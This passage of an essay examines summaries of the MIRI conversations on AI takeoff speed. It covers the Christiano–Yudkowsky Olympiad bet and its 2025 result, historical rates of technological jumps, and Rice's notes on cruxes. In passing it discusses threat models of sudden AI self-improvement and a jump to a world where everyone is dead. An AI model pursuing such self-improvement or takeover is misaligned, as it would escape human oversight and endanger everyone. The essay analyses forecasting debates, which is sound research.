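Both figures predate the essay, so they aren't evidence of whether it explained the debate well or changed anyone's mind. Nobody seems to have asked Alexander's readers what they thought each man believed, which would have been a better test of a summary.

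### The Olympiad bet

In a later log, Christiano and Yudkowsky were still looking for something to bet on. Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, an AI that learned Atari games from much less practice than earlier systems. Christiano wasn't impressed, because few people had been working on that problem and he expected smooth progress mainly in crowded fields. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he pointed to an event, he was told that the present was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind.

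Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Alexander describes it as whether AI would win "before 2025", which Yudkowsky thought "a little bit more likely". Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives the actual terms, which were whether an AI built before the contest could get a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put this below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%, so Yudkowsky thought it at least twice as likely.

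Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at less than 4%. He defined the hardest problem as usually problem 6, but as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold standard by solving five of the six problems. Both failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem.

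| Wording | Result | Whose forecast looks better |
|---|---|---|
| A gold medal "before 2025" (Alexander) | No. The best result was silver standard, in July 2024 | Christiano's |
| A gold medal in any contest from 2022 to 2025 (the bet) | Yes, in July 2025 | Yudkowsky's |
| The hardest problem in any of those contests (Christiano) | No | Christiano's, though Yudkowsky gave no figure |

In 2024, Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But under Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem, problem 3 counted instead, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The system failed to solve problem 3.

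Alexander's mistake about the date would have reversed the result. People who traded on the bet were confused about a related point. On the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had meant an AI built before the contest, not one that existed by the end of 2025. According to a comment under his original post, the market paid out for "yes" and Christiano confirmed it.

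Alexander advised readers to "update a little" toward Yudkowsky if AI won, and admitted that he hadn't worked out how the bet connected to the rest of the debate. Christiano had explained the connection in his post, writing that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by somewhat less if AI won in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened. But he also wrote that the bet provides little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. Yudkowsky therefore deserves credit for his forecast about mathematics, but the result is weak evidence about takeoff.

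### Takeoff speed since then

More direct evidence has mostly favoured Christiano so far. In February 2026, Alexander concluded on Astral Codex Ten that AI progress had been largely smooth and measurable. The main exception was around 2024, when the length of tasks AIs could handle began to grow faster after developers let them use more computing on each answer. Alexander thought this change was too small to count as the sort of upheaval Yudkowsky had predicted. He also thought self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. Of his conclusions, this is the most likely to go out of date, as AI does more of the work of AI research.

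World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's forecast is still open. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) have given it a 57% chance, below the 69% that Alexander reported. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that the forecast could fail even if AI itself improves steadily, because AI may have little effect on the whole economy until it is almost powerful enough to transform it. For example, if AI produced 0.1% of world output and this grew tenfold every year, it would add about 1% to output in the first year, 9% in the second and 90% in the third.

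## A competition entry and a reader's notes

Alexander's essay on Christiano inspired a student to try the same thing with another log. In April 2022 an effective altruism group at UC Berkeley announced a contest in *Calling for Student Submissions*, asking students to explain a difficult text on AI safety more clearly. The organisers cited Alexander as a model. Entrants had to add a new example or application, and prizes ran from $250 to $2,500. The contest drew 48 entries, and Callum McDougall, then at Cambridge, won one of the $500 prizes. He later founded ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety, and did research at Anthropic and DeepMind.

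A commenter on *Calling for Student Submissions* worried that an entry could look good but contain misunderstandings that only a specialist would catch. The organiser promised judges from the field, and two of them scored each entry. Shah had checked with the people being summarised, but the rules did not require students to do so.

McDougall chose a log in which nine people discuss technology forecasting over ten days, often covering several topics at once. He regroups it under three questions: what past technologies show about sudden jumps, whether competition leaves any valuable secrets to find, and why outstanding people are so rare. He admits that the division is a little artificial, but it unifies the chat, because all three questions bear on whether competition smooths out jumps.

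### How often technologies jump

McDougall cites historical evidence from AI Impacts, a research group that measures a jump by how many years of normal progress it represents. If a record usually rises by one unit a year and then rises by 100 units at once, that is a 100-year jump. The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused robust jumps of at least 100 years.

Some of these jumps mattered little. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 40 kilometres up, about six times the previous record, but was not much use as a weapon. Others came from crossing a threshold. The first plane able to fly the Atlantic non-stop was already much faster than any ship, so the record time for the crossing dropped suddenly. (McDougall dates this flight to 1909, ten years too early.) AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that people often cite as a leap in AI, is not on the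 list.

Ten out of 38 is 26%, but AI Impacts had looked for trends that might contain jumps and warned readers not to treat the result as a rate. Nuño Sempere, commenting on the log, tried to estimate a real rate from 50 technologies that he considered a random enough sample. He marked 12 of them, including one "maybe", as having a big jump. That gives 24%, which is close to 26% by coincidence.

Shah accepted three of Sempere's 12 cases (nuclear weapons, spaceflight and printing) and thought rockets and aluminium probably counted too. He was unconvinced by most of the others, or thought they had little to do with AI. Radar improved quickly during the war, for instance, but people were putting far more effort into it, and gradualists expect more effort to bring more progress. That leaves about five technologies in 50, or 10%.

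He also gave four reasons to go well below Sempere's 24% in the case of AI:

- The jump would have to come at one particular point, around human-level intelligence.
- People have worked on AI for 60 years, so they have probably made the easy discoveries.
- Nobody can point to anything in AI's future that resembles the new physics behind nuclear weapons.
- The jump in question is enormous. It goes from a world much like today's to one where everyone is dead.

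McDougall leaves out the last reason, so Shah and Sempere seem to be giving rival answers to the same question. McDougall also misreports Shah's number, writing that these considerations might bring the estimate down to 5%. Shah wrote "way lower than 5%", setting aside the chance that his whole model was mistaken. Shah gave smaller jumps a higher probability, including a one-year doubling of world output before a four-year doubling.

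The 5% came from a hypothetical rather than a measurement. Shah had asked Bensinger to suppose that one technology in 20 makes a sudden jump, and then used that rate as his starting point for AI.

Bensinger thought that no such rate would help much. He argued that the way earlier inventions turned out doesn't affect the physics, so anyone in 1800 estimating the power of a nuclear bomb should have thought about the physics of bombs and ignored the first steam engine. He compared using the general rate for AGI to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Shah replied with the example of a stranger called Alice. He said the probability that she has a fake skeleton hidden in her house should start below 10%, and go up if you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

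McDougall uses neither comparison, but together they show where Bensinger and Shah differ. Bensinger thinks we already know we are in the bookshop, because human intelligence has taken over the world once. Shah sees no sign yet that AGI will be anything other than today's AI scaled up. If he is right, a low starting rate makes sense. If he is wrong, it hardly matters whether the rate is 5% or 24%.

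### Secrets

The investor Peter Thiel uses "secret" to mean important information that people could discover but few know. Yudkowsky thinks there may well be such secrets on the way to AGI, and that the first group to find one could leave everyone else behind. Christiano doubts it, because technology usually takes a lot of work before it is worth much, and because a bigger reward attracts more people to the search. He thinks the Wright brothers could get ahead because the first aeroplanes were worth so little that hardly anyone else was trying to build one. Yudkowsky agrees that inventions often take a lot of work, but says that this sometimes means the work of 20 or 200 people, and that there isn't always a weaker predecessor that does much of the same job.

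McDougall looks for evidence in business. Elon Musk, Steve Jobs and Thiel have each succeeded several times, which is hard to attribute to luck. As counterevidence, he reports Karnofsky's observation that Thiel also backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, none of which came close to achieving them.

He doesn't explain why Karnofsky brought this up, though the reason is the best argument in this part of the log. If not knowing the physics was enough to give a sudden leap to AGI more than a 5% chance, Karnofsky could not see how to avoid giving more than 5% to countless startups that also promise a revolution and have a plausible story. Bensinger had already partly answered this by noting that general intelligence, unlike coffee, has taken over the world before.

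### The Sparse World Hypothesis

Yudkowsky had heard that Steve Jobs looked hard for a successor with 90% of his taste in design and found nobody, even though he could pay almost anything. Yudkowsky had similarly written the Sequences, a long series of essays, partly to produce people who could do his own work, and he judged that this had "largely failed".

He generalised from such cases to a "Sparse World Hypothesis", which holds that remarkable people have far fewer near-equals than you would expect on a planet of eight billion. A person has to pass several thresholds at once before their skills begin to build on each other, and very few do. Human brains are all much alike, and there are billions of them, while only a few groups will be trying to build AGI. If even remarkable people have so few near-equals, Yudkowsky argued, nobody should assume that the leading AI project will have close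 rivals.

Christiano answered that variation among people is weak evidence about AI progress. He said that he predicts each field from its own past, and that existing AI benchmarks resemble future AI much more than chief executives do. Batteries, solar panels and robots improve without surprises almost every year, so he thought Yudkowsky must be extrapolating in those fields too. Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists were deciding where their rule applied only after seeing the results.

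McDougall ends the exchange around here and omits Shulman, who had a better reply. Shulman said that ordinary statistics already predict a shortage of people like Jobs, because very few people are near the top on several traits at once. For example, if a job needs four unrelated traits and only 1% of people have enough of each, one person in 100 million qualifies, or about 80 people on Earth, and most of them work on something else. The same kind of data led Shulman to expect the leaders in a new technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers, so he could accept the story about Jobs and still expect AI projects to have rivals.

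The story is also poorly sourced. When Ngo asked where it came from, Yudkowsky said he was remembering something that an acquaintance, Nick Beckstead, had just told him.

### A summary of a summary

McDougall openly relies on Alexander's essay for the basic dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, so he repeats its gaps. Like Alexander, he omits Yudkowsky's reply that evolution's aims don't matter, and his readers have no way to tell that Yudkowsky made it.

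McDougall repeats the example of the company with no sales department to show what Christiano thinks won't happen with AGI. McDougall credits the example to Alexander, but someone summarising McDougall could easily attribute it to Christiano. McDougall also omits things that Alexander kept, such as a line about runaway growth quoted from Christiano. This makes the future Christiano predicts sound tamer, much as MIRI's index does.

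Summaries of summaries tend to get worse in this way because each writer can choose only from what the previous one kept. Reading the source doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since McDougall's mistake about the 5% concerns a comment he had read himself.

McDougall's best addition from outside the log is Gato, a DeepMind system from May 2022 that used a single network to play games, caption images and control a robot arm. One LessWrong user called it "a gut shock" and another "thoroughly underwhelming". McDougall points out that a gradualist could see Gato as the weak early version of general AI, while Yudkowsky's side could say it wasn't general in any way that matters.

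### Issa Rice's notes

Rice's notes on the MIRI conversations list three logs and summarise two of them, leaving the row for "Takeoff Speeds" blank. Rice puts the summaries and personal reactions in separate columns, so readers can easily tell the debaters' arguments from Rice's opinions of them.

The log on AI capability gains was "frustrating to read", in Rice's words, because Ngo and Yudkowsky spent too long on how people ought to reason and too little on AI. Rice wished that Soares had moderated more firmly, and takes the two main cruxes from him:

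- Can "non-scary" AI end the period in which someone might destroy the world? Yudkowsky thinks this needs a very powerful AI. Ngo seems to think weaker AI could do it.
- Will people have a long stretch of "pre-scary" AI to study before the dangerous kind arrives? Yudkowsky would be surprised by one, and Ngo seems to expect it.

These questions could have different answers. For instance, weak AI might never make the world safe but still give researchers years of practice. Shah's crux about alignment research is one version of the question about non-scary AI.

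Rice's cruxes are more useful than MIRI's list of topics, since they give each man's answer and explain why Ngo kept asking what was the hardest thing a non-scary AI could do. But Rice had to infer Ngo's answers from the questions Ngo asked. Yudkowsky doubted there would be a long stretch, but according to Rice, he said that no single principle ruled out five years of dramatic economic growth without a catastrophe, and that several things would have to go differently from how he expected. Researchers have now had five years of increasingly capable AI to study, which favours Ngo, although the dramatic growth has not come.

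Rice was harder on the document in which Ngo set out his positive case, asking, "What even is the case here?" Rice had to reread it several times to piece together an argument. In this reconstruction, AGI is hard to build, which leaves more time. Meanwhile, narrower AI keeps improving and misbehaves in ways that alarm governments. The United States and China then stop AI progress everywhere except in a joint project, with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons.

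Rice warns that this involves reading between the lines, and it makes Ngo's plan look easier than he thought it was. Ngo compared only the effort of keeping other countries from taking the lead in AI to that of the weapons bans. He thought a joint project would take as much effort as the Apollo programme, and he called all these estimates "wild speculations". In the margin, Yudkowsky wrote that even keeping other countries back would take effort closer to that of the First World War.

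The reconstruction also omits most of Ngo's reasons for expecting narrower AI to achieve so much. He argued that chimpanzees lack our science mainly because they are bad at learning from each other, rather than because their brains work in a fundamentally different way. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so he didn't expect them to make the sudden gain that humans made by learning from each other. He expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while still falling short of AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one designing tiny machines that protein-built factories could make.

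### Operating the other side's model

At the end of the forecasting log, Soares said that each side had trouble "operating" the other's model. Yudkowsky and Bensinger could not use gradualism without making bad predictions about Steve Jobs, and Christiano and Karnofsky could not use the idea of secrets without making bad predictions about startups.

Christiano had just tried to sharpen the debate by asking whether GPT-3 would "foom", meaning improve itself into a superintelligence, if engineers first put five person-years of work into it. Yudkowsky could not tell which answer either of them was supposed to give, and guessed that Christiano would say no. Christiano said it would, but very slowly. He explained in the comments that it might take a billion copies billions of years, on hardware that never broke down. Nobody can run that test, but the exchange supports Soares's remark, since Yudkowsky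 guessed wrong about someone he had been debating for weeks.

Ngo came to think that "different underlying attitudes towards high-level abstractions" had held the discussions back, a judgement that the LessWrong user Vaniver quoted in the question session on the MIRI logs. An abstraction here is a general idea, such as consequentialism or self-improvement, applied to many cases.

Rice's notes contain an example. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued against the economist Robin Hanson that AI would advance suddenly by improving itself. AI then advanced quickly in a more ordinary way, as people built larger systems. Yudkowsky concluded that he had made a correct argument about a different subject, while Ngo concluded that ideas like self-improvement are messier to apply to the real world than Yudkowsky had thought. They agreed about what had happened, so more facts of the same kind would not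 have settled their disagreement.

Ngo advised pausing the debate over Yudkowsky's worldview and trying to "inhabit it deeply enough to rederive his conclusions", in the hope of finding clearer cruxes. Vaniver wondered whether Yudkowsky argues from one detailed picture of the future, while his opponents say things that are merely not absurd. Christiano answered that he imagines many possible futures, as if sampling at random, and that he and Yudkowsky probably differ more in how they communicate than in how they think.

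Soares thought hopeful people often list good features of a future without checking that one world could have them all, like someone who claims to be picturing a number that is both even and odd. He asked Shah to describe a single hopeful world to Yudkowsky in great detail. Shah told Vaniver that he had given a fairly concrete answer every time someone asked for one, and offered to add detail to any of his stories.
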